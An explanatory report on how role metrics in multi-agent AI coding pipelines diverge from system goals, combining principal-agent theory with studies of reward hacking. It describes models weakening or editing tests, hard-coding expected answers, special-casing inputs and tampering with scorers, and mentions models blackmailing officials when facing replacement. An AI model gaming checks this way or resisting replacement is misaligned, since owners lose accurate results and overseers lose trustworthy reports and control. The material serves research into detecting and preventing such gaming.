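# Goodhart effects between role metrics and system goals in multi-agent AI pipelines

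## Roles, metrics and goals in a multi-agent pipeline

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, such as reading a file or running a command, receives the result, and chooses again until it finishes a task. A multi-agent pipeline splits one task among several agents, each of which does a part and passes its output on. People who build these pipelines name the roles as a company would, with planners, coders, testers and reviewers. Like companies, they also judge each role by its own measure, called a role metric, because judging the finished work is slow and sometimes impossible before release. They hope that good scores on the role metrics will add up to the system goal, which is what they want from the whole pipeline, but the scores can improve while the finished work gets worse.

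An agent usually gets its role from a prompt. *MetaGPT* (2023), an early framework modelled on a software company, gives each of its five roles a name, profile, goal and constraints, and gives some roles tools that others lack. These prompts can contain little detail about the role. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) reprints the prompts for an engineer and a reviewer in a MetaGPT team, and both open with the same sentence about being an expert with a goal. The reviewer's prompt differs mainly in its answer format, which ends in either LGTM ("looks good to me") or the opposite verdict, LBTM.

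An orchestrator, which may be an ordinary program or another agent, divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* describes three arrangements as the most common in production: agents working in a fixed order, agents working side by side on independent tasks, and a loop in which one agent refines work that another evaluates. Agents pass work to each other through handoffs, and a gate is a check that work must pass before the pipeline continues. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes both in a commercial design product. The planner writes its plan into the shared code repository, and the builder reloads the plan and code from there. The agents send each other no summaries. A person has to approve one exact version of the code before it goes to the test environment. Of the five changes that reached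 this gate, three went to a test release and two stopped.

### The payment bug

This report uses an invented team as its example from here on. An online shop has a bug that charges some customers twice when the payment provider responds slowly and they press Pay again. The owners ask their pipeline to make the shop charge each order once, take payment for both orders if a customer really does place two identical ones, and leave the refund code alone.

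A sound fix for double charges attaches the order's number to every charge so that the provider can recognise a repeat. Refusing any second charge of the same amount to the same card within a minute also stops double charges, but it is a poor fix because it turns away customers who go back for a second concert ticket.

A planner breaks the request into steps, a coder edits the payment code, a tester writes tests, a reviewer approves or rejects the change, and a summariser writes the note that the owners read before release. The code has to pass two gates, the tests and the reviewer's approval.

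| Role | Role metric | How the score can rise while the fix gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Share of planned steps that the other agents complete | The plan keeps to easy steps and leaves out the awkward one, telling a repeated charge from a real second order |
| Coder | Visible tests passed (tests whose content or results the coder can use while working) | The code refuses every second charge of the same amount, which satisfies the tests |
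| Tester | Coverage, the share of code lines that the tests run | The tests run every line and check almost nothing about what the customer pays |
| Reviewer | Number of defects flagged | The review lists a dozen naming quibbles and misses the refused orders |
| Summariser | Brevity | The note drops the sentence admitting that nobody tested two identical orders |

*AgentForge* (Kumar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug-fixing system that comes close to this. Its planner, coder, tester, debugger and critic are five prompts to a language model under one orchestrator. The coder's change runs against the tester's tests in an isolated container. If a test fails, the debugger receives the error output and tries again, up to three times. At the end, the critic returns PASS or FAIL. The system solved 40% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports with tests attached.

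Kumar and colleagues count a fix as successful if the benchmark tests that failed before it now pass and those that passed before still pass. During a run, however, the loop depends on other tests, which the tester writes from the coder's code and the planner's description of the step, without access to the original request. The check that the debugger works against therefore differs from the measure of success, even when no one tries to exploit the difference.

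### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. Most people now know it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Calling this a law slightly overstates it, because how badly a measure fails depends on how its errors are distributed, and in mild cases it hardly fails at all. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works out this dependence in a simple model.

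A Goodhart effect occurs when a measure stops tracking a goal because someone or something optimises the measure. For example, coverage is a fair guide to the quality of a test suite written without coverage in mind, but a much worse one once the tester works to raise it.

Reward hacking, a narrower term, means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the score is produced, without doing the intended task. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace it to Goodhart's law and list several near-synonyms, including "specification gaming". *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into two overlapping kinds that need different repairs. In the first, the score itself is flawed, and the agent follows the rules but defeats their purpose. The coder that refuses all second charges is an example, and the repair is to change what earns the score. In the second,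 the scoring is reasonable but the agent's environment allows too much. If the payment coder has permission to edit the test file and deletes the failing test, better tests will not help much, because the problem is in the permissions.

A Goodhart effect can occur without any exploit or malice. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites work explaining how qualities that a finite evaluation omits can go unimproved. A summariser under pressure to be short will eventually drop warnings, because they take up words and its score doesn't reward keeping them.

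### How a metric reaches an agent

Recording a role metric does not by itself change how a pipeline behaves. *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides methods for improving agents into those that change the model's parameters and those that do not, such as feedback, stored experience and collaboration. For role metrics, it helps to split the second group into feedback within a run and selection. Together with training, these are the three channels through which a metric can affect the pipeline.

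In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and a program scores them. An update then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the high-scoring kind of attempt more likely. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual set-up for coding agents. The agent receives an old version of a public repository and the report of a bug that somebody later fixed. A program then scores the agent's patch with tests that fail on the old version and pass after the real fix. Passing those tests only approximates a correct fix, so the update reinforces tricks that pass as well as real repairs.

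Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied reward hacking in small grid puzzles where the agent receives one reward and a second, hidden score measures what the researchers wanted. When they trained open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward, that reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and in some cases fell. They attribute this to the models being too competent at the start, which led them to find a locally rewarding routine at once and settle into it before trying the safe one.

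Feedback does not change the agent's weights. The agent submits work, learns that it failed, and revises until it passes or runs out of attempts. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the feedback is wrong. It took programming problems with several visible tests and swapped the expected outputs of two of them, so that no correct program could pass both. On each turn the model saw one failing test and could change only its own code. Across 184 such problems, all six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less accurate over the turns. In one case a model began with a program that passed every valid test, including sixteen hidden ones, then changed it to satisfy a false test and failed most of the hidden ones. In the payment example, a single mistaken expectation from the tester could lead the coder to abandon a good fix.

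Training and feedback can also reinforce each other. After reinforcement learning on coding tasks, Chen and colleagues counted more of these errors: 196 instead of 61 for one model and 855 instead of 229 for another. (GPT-5 did the counting, and agreed with the researchers' own labels on 47 of 50 examples.)

Selection requires no change in any agent. A person or program keeps the outputs with the best scores, or sends the next job to the agent that has scored best so far. In the routing pattern that Willison's *building effective agents* summarises from Anthropic's guide, an initial call decides which model gets a task. This becomes a selection channel as soon as scores inform the decision. Suppose three coders submit fixes for the payment bug. Two use order numbers and fail a badly written test, while the third blocks repeated amounts and passes. The orchestrator keeps the third, so the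 shop gets the worst fix even though no coder exploited the test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example. If long answers tend to be good only because informative answers are long, then picking answers by a score that rewards length yields longer answers but no better ones.

Selection can also carry over from one job to the next. When the critic in AgentForge returns a PASS, the system stores the task and its code in memory. It later gives the planner the most similar past cases, so a shortcut that passes once can reappear as an example.

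### Whether a prompted agent optimises anything

Most agents in pipelines are off-the-shelf models with a role prompt, and nobody trains them on their role metric. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego, 2026) notes, in another context, that a classical reinforcement learner has its goal in every update, whereas a prompt states an intention in words and supplies "no formal optimization target". If that is right, agents seem to game their metrics only in a metaphorical sense.

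They are right about the prompt, I think most engineers would agree, but the prompt is only part of the system.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the researchers had only prompted two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a failing test was enough to change the behaviour of both. Liss and colleagues' own remedy illustrates selection. They built a control layer around two prompted agents, a website's sales assistant and a simulated visitor. The central part of this layer learns from scores which of four persuasion strategies the assistant should use. In some 60,000 simulated conversations, 78.1% of visitors agreed to speak to an adviser, against 46.1% with a prompt alone. The two agents together optimised a formal target, although neither acquired one itself. The designers also expected the score to encourage empty successes, so they counted an agreement only if the visitor's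 measured resistance had dropped, to exclude visitors who were merely being polite.

Earlier training also matters, since commercial models have typically already been trained with reinforcement learning on code and mathematics. An agent can find information about scoring without being given any hint. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) does not mention evaluation in its system prompt and studies agents that come across a parser, a metadata file or a scoring script while exploring their workspace as a normal part of a task.

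The objection still holds in one situation, when a summariser runs once, sees no score, and nobody chooses among its outputs. A role metric can then affect the summariser only through what its model had already learned. If the prompt requires brevity and the note is too short, the agent has followed a bad instruction.

### Four causes that look alike

Suppose the shop releases the fix and honest customers' second orders are refused. The owners see that the tests passed but the result is bad, which has at least four possible explanations.

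The coder may have gamed the metric, choosing the crude rule because it passed. It may not have known the system goal, because the planner didn't pass on the condition about identical orders. It may have known the condition and tried the sound fix, but lacked the skill to get it right. Or it may have pursued a goal that was in neither the request nor the metric, such as keeping access to the payment system.

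An agent that doesn't know the system's goal can fail in ways that look like gaming a metric. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) reports that MetaGPT's agents, each working from the previous role's output, left files where the architect's design put them instead of where the task expected them. No metric is needed to explain this, or to explain several of the production failures that Pang and colleagues list, such as an approval that goes stale when the code changes, or a reviewer that repeats the builder's conclusion because it started from the same premise.

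One way to check is to tell the agent the goal and see what changes. Çağatan and Zhao did this in a puzzle called Boat Race, where the aim is to complete laps but the agent can collect reward by stepping on and off a single tile. When they added the aim to prompts that had withheld it, the hidden score of one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, rose from −9 to 22. A reasoning model from the same family reached 48 without being told the aim, and they conclude that ambiguity is not the main problem. But the Instruct model's visible score also rose, from −20 to 7. Since the model was originally doing badly on the visible score too, confusion explains its behaviour better than gaming does.

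Lack of skill is easiest to see when the metric and the goal are the same, because there is nothing to game. In another of the puzzles, where the visible reward is the true score, GPT-5-mini averaged −34 when about 40 was possible. In one run, it walked into lava after misjudging where the safe gap was. A model can also score well because it misunderstands the task. A Qwen3 model did very well on a puzzle about accepting shutdown because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

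A goal of the agent's own is the hardest of the four to establish. Such an agent should keep pursuing its goal even when that lowers its score, which an agent gaming the metric has no reason to do. The boundary between the two may also shift during training. Wang and colleagues review evidence that models trained on harmless-looking shortcuts can go on to deceive and to game their overseers more broadly.

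The following sections cover metric gaming. A case belongs there only if it meets some version of three conditions: the role score held or rose while the result got worse, the agent had the information and skill to do better, and a different metric, or none, would have led to different work. The pressure from the metric may come through training, feedback or selection.

The swapped tests of Chen and colleagues come close to meeting all of these conditions, at least where the model had already written a correct program from a full statement of the problem. But the most common error for most of their models was to conclude from the false test that they had misread the problem and then solve a different one, which is closer to being misled than to gaming the test. Writing the false answer directly into the code is much easier to classify as gaming. In the model whose errors rose from 229 to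 855 after training, such cases rose from 73 to 435.

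## Why a better role score can mean a worse result

Companies had this problem long before AI pipelines existed. Economists study it in principal-agent theory, where one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, whose interests differ and whose work the principal cannot fully observe. In the payment example, the shop's owners are the principal of the whole pipeline, and the orchestrator is the principal of the coder.

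Hidden action, also called moral hazard, is conduct the principal cannot see after handing over the task, such as how hard an employee works. Hidden information, or adverse selection, is something the agent knows beforehand and the principal does not, such as a failing gearbox in a used car the agent is selling. Either can cause agency loss, the gap between what the principal wanted and what the agent delivered.

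*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives a small example of hidden action. The owner of a gold mine cannot see whether a miner works hard. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage, which the example sets at zero, the miner does not work hard and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. If the owner instead pays $100 for a good find and nothing otherwise, the miner works hard and the expected profit rises to about $1,433.

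The bonus works because the owner pays for gold, which is what the owner wants. A role metric usually measures only part of what a pipeline's owners want, and in that case the theory gives quite different advice.

### Rewarding one task among several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute over paying American teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test, and thought a fixed wage would be better.

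In the model, an agent divides effort among several tasks at a private cost. Only some of the tasks can be measured. The principal pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured unit, and the agent does more of each task until the next unit costs more than it earns.

Suppose a principal can measure only one of an agent's two tasks, and the agent would do some of the other without pay. If there is no measurement error, the best rate of pay for the measured task is v₁ − k·v₂, where v₁ is the value to the principal of one more unit of the measured task, v₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and k is the number of units of the unmeasured task the agent drops for each extra unit of the measured one. Suppose a tester's coverage is worth 3 a unit and its careful checking is worth 5. If each unit of coverage displaces half a unit of checking, the best rate is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, a sixth of what coverage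 is worth. If it displaces a whole unit, the best rate is −2, so the owners should pay the tester to cover less. If the tasks help each other, k is negative and the rate should exceed v₁.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also work through an extreme case, a contractor remodelling a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care the contractor takes, and without care the job is worthless. The contractor doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours, and for a fixed price will divide those hours between speed and care as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes time spent on speed more rewarding than time spent on care, so the contractor stops taking care, and the homeowner does best to offer no bonus.

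A reviewer scored on the number of defects it flags is in a similar position. Flags are easy to count, but nobody has a measure of whether the reviewer thought about the customer who buys a second ticket, and a review that skips this is worth little.

A high score can also come from manipulation, which is different from neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in a footnote that in 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Their model can include such manipulation, in which case the principal has to weigh the effort an incentive wastes on it against the real work the incentive brings.

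Besides lowering the rate, an employer can ban an activity outright, as offices ban personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a 2% limit. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that such restrictions should be tightest where performance is hardest to measure. An employer can also give one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another person the rest, with weak ones. A pipeline that separates coding from reviewing does something like this, but some tasks can't be separated. For example, the tester that runs a line of code also has to check the result.

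Making a single reward stronger or weaker cannot fix how employees divide their effort between tasks. Corts (2007) gives the example of employees who both sell and look after customers. If the firm measures only sales, it cannot adjust the balance between the two.

### How much of the value a metric can capture

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by their risk and distortion. Risk comes from noise in the measure. Distortion is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what the principal values, and it can be calculated exactly in a simple model.

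Suppose the payment coder does *a* units of real repair and *b* units of test-weakening, which means loosening or deleting checks so that the code passes. Each unit of repair adds 2 to the value the owners get and each unit of weakening subtracts 1, so the value is 2a − b. The metric, tests passed, is a + b. The coder's effort is (a² + b²)/2, so each further unit of either takes more effort than the last.

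With reward strength *w*, the coder maximises w(a + b) − (a² + b²)/2, so it chooses a = b = w. The surplus (value minus cost) is then w − w², which peaks at ¼ when w = ½. A coder that worked directly for the owners' value would choose a = 2 and b = −1, strengthening a test instead of weakening one, and the surplus would be 2½. Rewarding the metric therefore yields at most a tenth of the available surplus.

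Geometry gives the same figure. The weights in the value, (2, −1), and those in the metric, (1, 1), are two arrows about 72 degrees apart, and the square of the cosine of that angle is one tenth. In general, if **d** holds the value's weights and **y** the metric's, the best attainable share of the ideal surplus is

(**d**·**y**)² / ((**d**·**d**)(**y**·**y**)) = cos² of the angle between them.

Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, derives the share of surplus a metric captures from a formula published by Feltham and Xie in 1994. The share is the squared cosine of the angle between the metric and the goal, whereas Baker had proposed the cosine itself as the measure. The metric captures all of the surplus at 0 degrees, half at 45 and none at 90. Beyond 90 degrees the share is positive again, but only because the formula lets the principal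 penalize high scores by setting a negative rate.

The result assumes that value and metric are plain weighted sums without noise, and that the tasks are independent and take equal effort. Budde's example shows how much independence matters. The principal values only one of two tasks while the metric counts both, so the squared cosine is one half. But if doing either task makes the other easier, the attainable share is three quarters, because even an agent working only for the principal would do some of the second task. A metric that counts a coder's explanatory comments along with its repairs could be less harmful than it looks if writing the comments helps the coder understand the bug.

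Nobody knows the weights for a real pipeline, so the formula is not much use for calculation. But it does show why adjusting the strength of a reward can be futile, because *w* changes the length of the coder's arrow but not its direction.

### From a useful metric to a harmful one

In the example so far, the value before costs is 2w − w, or w, so more pressure always means more value, although much less than the score suggests. A linear model cannot describe a metric that helps at first and does harm later.

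Making the damage from test-weakening grow with its square, so that the value is 2a − b², is enough to produce the reversal. This is plausible for a test suite because the first check the coder loosens may have been stricter than necessary, but later ones protect things customers rely on, and fewer checks remain to catch a mistake. The coder still chooses a = b = w because neither its metric nor its cost has changed. The table also includes a version in which the coder is not permitted to edit tests, so *b* is zero.

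| Reward strength *w* | Score, tests editable | Value, tests editable | Score, tests locked | Value, tests locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | −3 | 3 | 6 |

The coder is still doing more real repair when the value turns negative. At w = 3 it does three times as much as at w = 1. But each further unit of repair adds 2, while each further unit of weakening subtracts about 2b, so past w = 1 the damage grows faster than the benefit. Anyone watching only the score would see steady improvement. Locking the tests halves the score at every strength, so a team that compared the two set-ups by score would wrongly choose to leave the tests unlocked.

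A program doesn't get tired, but the coder's "cost" can represent the penalty that developers often subtract from the reward in reinforcement learning when a model drifts from its starting behaviour. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. If the starting coder's *a* and *b* follow independent bell curves centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and training shifts only their averages, this divergence is exactly (a² + b²)/2. In real models, it is still roughly quadratic for small changes to the weights. Reward strength then corresponds to one divided by the size of the penalty, so cutting the penalty to a third moves the coder from the first row of the table to the last.

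Unlike a penalty on effort, a penalty on drift depends on how unfamiliar the behaviour is to the starting model, so it is small for a shortcut that the model already takes fairly often. Suppose the penalty for weakening tests is half as large for another model, at b²/4 instead of b²/2. Its optimum is then b = 2w, and at w = 1 it has a score of 3 and a value of −2, compared with a score of 2 and a value of 1 for the original coder. A company could therefore replace the model behind its coder, keep the prompt, metric and training settings, and get a higher score with a worse result.

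When nobody retrains the agents, the number of attempts limits how strongly the pipeline can optimize for a role's score. An orchestrator that keeps the highest-scoring of a hundred patches will end up with a more extreme patch than one that chooses among three, and a coder with twenty retries has more chances to stumble on a shortcut than one with two.

### Four ways for the link to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart effects: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can occur in the payment team.

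Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. Every score contains some luck, so picking the highest score also favors lucky ones. If an orchestrator ranks many coders by a test score in which luck and true quality vary equally, and both follow bell curves, the winner's true quality will on average be only half as far above the mean as its score. The winner is still the best choice available.

The summariser's brevity metric is an example of extremal Goodhart. Among ordinary release notes, shorter ones may well be better because the long ones ramble. But nobody had seen ten-word notes when that pattern held, so it is no evidence that they would be better too. The coder's squared damage in the table is similar, because it is harmless near the starting point and ruinous further out.

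Coverage fails for a causal reason. It correlates with quality because careful testers tend to run most of the code, but their care produces both. A tester that calls every function without checking the results raises coverage without improving quality. The planner's completion rate has the same weakness. A planner that understands the job writes steps that other agents can finish, but deleting a difficult step also raises the rate, without improving the planner's understanding.

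In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with a different aim uses the metric for its own purpose. A coder that recognises the test suite's dummy card number and returns the expected answer only for that card is an example if its aim is to pass the tests.

The difference affects which repairs work. Adding tests reduces the effect of luck on the score, and limiting optimisation pressure keeps the summariser within the range where brevity indicates quality. Neither repair does much about the coder with the dummy card, which could learn to recognise the new tests too.

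### Does an AI agent need goals of its own?

The adversarial case seems to require an agent that has goals. Rauba and colleagues accept this requirement when they argue that builders should treat multi-agent systems as principal-agent problems. They consider a supervisor agent that splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the answers, and they base their argument on private information and conflicting goals.

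There is strong evidence that agents hold private information. Each agent works from its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, and sees files and tool results that the supervisor does not. The supervisor may not see the agent's reasoning either, and the agent's later explanation may not match how it reached its answer. The supervisor could demand all the intermediate work, but it would then have to process that work, and language models tend to lose information in long inputs. As Rauba and colleagues point out, there would be little reason to delegate if checking took no effort.

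On their account, private information does no harm as long as the agents report truthfully and share the supervisor's aims. The argument therefore depends on conflicting goals, which they illustrate with scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the principal does not share. They cite experiments in which models facing replacement in simulated companies blackmailed officials or leaked secrets. They call it hidden action when a model misbehaves now and conceals it. A model that behaves well to earn trust it means to abuse later is a case of hidden information, because it conceals what type of agent it is.

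A model's willingness to blackmail someone when threatened with replacement is weak evidence for a theory of ordinary pipelines. The shop's tester faces no such threat, and we can infer little from blackmail about whether a model will write an empty test.

The conflict can arise without such a foundation, though. The coder in the table has no wish to survive and no secret plan, only the objective of maximising the metric its designers assigned, minus a cost. It still brings the owners' value down to −3. Rauba and colleagues come close to this point when they answer the objection that language models are not the rational agents of economic theory. They reply that developers explicitly train and deploy these agents to optimise objective functions. If a role metric is that objective, the agent's aim differs from the system goal wherever the metric does, and agency loss follows without any scheming.

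Hidden action also means something slightly different in a pipeline, where much of it stays hidden because nobody, human or model, has time to read the record. A pipeline can log every command and every edited line, whereas an employer cannot record everything an employee does. The weakened tests, for example, are in the change that the coder submits, where anyone could read them.

### Which assumptions fail

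The workers in principal-agent theory want wages, dislike risk and can turn the job down. A language model has no use for money and is assigned its role without being asked. An agency relationship also legally requires both parties to agree to it, and Gabison and Xian (2025) argue in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that current language-model agents cannot give real agreement. They also point out that anyone who wants to realign an agent's incentives must either understand what "motivates" it or assume that it responds as people do.

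Losing the option to refuse matters least, because in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the fixed part of the pay only settles how the two sides share the gains. It doesn't affect how the agent divides its effort, so it doesn't change the distortion.

Economists have traditionally used risk aversion to explain why firms don't tie all pay to results, since employees would then suffer for bad luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result about the house contractor doesn't depend on risk aversion, because they prove it for a contractor who is indifferent to risk as well. Their result about dividing jobs does depend on it, because the gain from sorting tasks by how easily the principal can measure them comes from paying workers less to bear risk. If the workers don't mind risk, any division that balances the workload does equally well. The proof therefore gives no reason to separate coding from reviewing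 among agents that are indifferent to risk, though there may be other good reasons to do so.

Secret scoring rules do less to prevent gaming when an agent is not risk-averse. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies an agent who alone knows which of two tasks is easier and is tempted to concentrate on it. Keeping the agent unsure which task will earn more reduces this gaming, because a risk-averse agent hedges by doing both. An agent that maximises its average reward has no reason to hedge, so if a pipeline's designers merely hide the weights on two known measures, it will respond to the weights it expects on average and still favour the easier task.

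Training reward, like wages, changes what an agent does, but it does so by altering the agent rather than offering it something it wants. An employee taken off piece rates can slow down and take more care the next morning, whereas a model trained to raise coverage keeps the habit after the reward is removed, and the habit may persist when the model is used in another company's pipeline.

Holmstrom and Milgrom make the less usual assumption that a worker will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the principal asks. This fits language models fairly well, since a prompted model also does the job because somebody asked. For a model, the equivalent of a fixed wage is an instruction with no score attached. The contractor result suggests that this may be the best arrangement for a role whose most important work nobody can measure. The analogy is loose, because a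 model brings habits from earlier training and is not indifferent to how it divides its work.

### A contract in tokens

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, replace these human assumptions with the actual costs of operating an AI agent. They assume a market where the agent belongs to a separate business. The agent chooses between a cheap model and a stronger, more expensive one, and decides how many tokens to use. (Tokens are the chunks of text by which model providers bill usage.) The principal sees only the quality of the output and pays the agent a fixed share of the output's value.

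This share replaces a wage, and the token bill replaces tiring effort. The agent's payoff is its share minus the bill, with no adjustment for risk. The agent refuses the work, using no tokens, if its share is too small to cover even the first useful ones.

In the model, quality rises quickly with the first tokens and then levels off towards a ceiling. For a single model with threshold τ, the principal does best by offering the agent a share equal to the square root of τ. If the threshold is 4%, the best offer is 20%, and the agent stops at 80% of the ceiling. Offering the agent everything would raise quality to 96% of the ceiling but leave the principal with nothing. The agent stops early because it pays for every token and receives a fifth of what the token produces.

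Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to small open models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, then used a simple learning algorithm as the agent. For one pair of Llama models on the mathematics questions, the theory predicted a switch to the larger model at a share of 0.367, and the algorithm learned to switch at 0.409. They also prompted a much stronger language model to make the same decisions, and it made broadly the right choice of model but not of token budget. A prompted agent may therefore follow an incentive only roughly, even when it can read the terms.

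The contract deals with agents that spend too little or quietly use a cheaper model. Inside a single company, it applies only if the designers charge each agent for its tokens, since the agent doesn't otherwise pay for them. It also measures quality as the share of correct answers to questions with known solutions, and in the main model checking answers costs nothing. The principal is paying for exactly what it wants, as the mine owner did with gold, and the agent has no tests to weaken. To describe the payment coder, the model would also have to let agents spend tokens on raising measured quality without improving real quality.

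## Coders that satisfy the tests instead of the request

A coder in a pipeline usually works until the visible tests pass, so it can spend effort on passing them in ways that don't help the owners. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, argue that the tests then act as a reward even if nobody trains the coder on them, because any program that passes ends the loop. Far more programs pass a finite set of tests than meet the request behind them. Sion and April measure this gap by subtracting the share of programs that pass held-out tests from the share that pass the visible ones. If 95% of a coder's programs pass the visible tests and 70% pass held-out tests written from the same specification, the gap is 25 percentage points.

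A gap doesn't prove that the coder gamed the tests, since a coder that tries to meet the request but overlooks an unusual case also adds to it. A gap isn't inevitable either. The programs were correct in Sion and April's own study of three services that keep records between requests.

### Four kinds of shortcut

Suppose one of the payment team's tests keeps failing. The coder could weaken or delete the test. It could special-case the test by recognising its input and returning the expected answer. It could interfere with the scorer by tampering with whatever runs the tests or compares the results, or by getting at answers it isn't supposed to see. Or it could build only what the tests check. For instance, if the tests call the new charging function directly, the coder can write a correct function and never connect it to the Pay button.

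Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking by what the model exploits. They class rewriting tests with tampering with tools or logs, because in each case the model changes what people use to check its work. File permissions can block some of this tampering, but they can't block special-casing, which the coder does entirely within its own code. Code that handles only what the tests check is the hardest to judge, because it may simply be unfinished.

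### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed the doubt about intent by setting tasks that a coder can pass only by breaking its instructions. The tasks came from SWE-bench, whose bugs often span several files, and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. A language model altered the tests to conflict with the written task description. One version changed a single expected answer, and the other added a check that contradicted an existing one. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered test that the known correct fix still passed, which left 349 tasks in each version.

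The coder could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Its prompt told it not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if it found a flawed one. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory checks. It passed only 2.9% of the contest problems with one changed answer.

Models differed in how they cheated. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats. GPT-5 and o3 edited tests too, but they also special-cased answers, rigged comparisons to succeed, and wrote code whose output for the same input depended on what had happened before. Each of these four methods made up more than 14% of their cheats, as classified by a language model.

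Prompt wording made a large difference on small problems. On the contest problems with contradictory checks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest, although o3 still cheated on 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

Giving the coder an alternative to passing the tests worked better there. When Zhong and colleagues let it end the task by asking for a person's help, GPT-5's cheating rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The change had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating therefore depended on a loop that rewarded only a pass. An orchestrator creates the same pressure if it sends the payment coder back after every failure and provides no way to report a bad test.

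People can disagree about how bad some of this conduct is. Zhong and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a mistaken check and correctly explained why it was wrong. Many developers would welcome that correction, but the model had been instructed to leave the decision to somebody else. In a team, the tester might have had a reason for the check that the coder couldn't see.

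### Tests that an honest program can pass

Most tests in a working pipeline can be passed, so rates measured on impossible tasks are a poor guide to ordinary work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, nearly all of them solvable. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder containing the problem, a solution file, the visible tests and the script that ran them, and it could edit all of these files. The researchers held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem. They flagged suspicious solutions using the held-out tests, a check for edited test files and language-model judges, then reviewed the flagged solutions themselves.

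Clear reward hacking was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers on one problem, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on three. Google's Gemini CLI never hard-coded an answer. It changed the test script once, but the program it submitted was correct.

Claude Code also submitted what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions on 20.7% of these problems. These have some real structure but don't solve the general problem. One might solve small inputs properly but return zero for all large ones, because zero is usually right. Gabor and colleagues count these solutions as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, because they could be the best the agent could do. Three of them passed every visible and held-out test, so even a gap of zero doesn't guarantee a correct program.

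On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the jump is large. Gabor and colleagues think it makes sense because on some of these problems the tests accept only one arbitrarily chosen valid answer, and an agent can hardly pass without hard-coding that answer or changing the tests. The rates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are well above those that Zhong and colleagues found on altered contest problems. Gabor and colleagues suggest that a model may be more willing to hard-code a different correct answer than a false one.

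For the May 2026 version, Gabor and colleagues ran ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in the same set-up. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, reward hacking started at a high rate with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and fell with each advance in capability. Across all developers, they found no significant trend over time. They warn that the benchmark stayed the same while the models got better at solving it. A model that can solve a problem has little need to cheat on it, so the models may now be cheating on harder problems instead.

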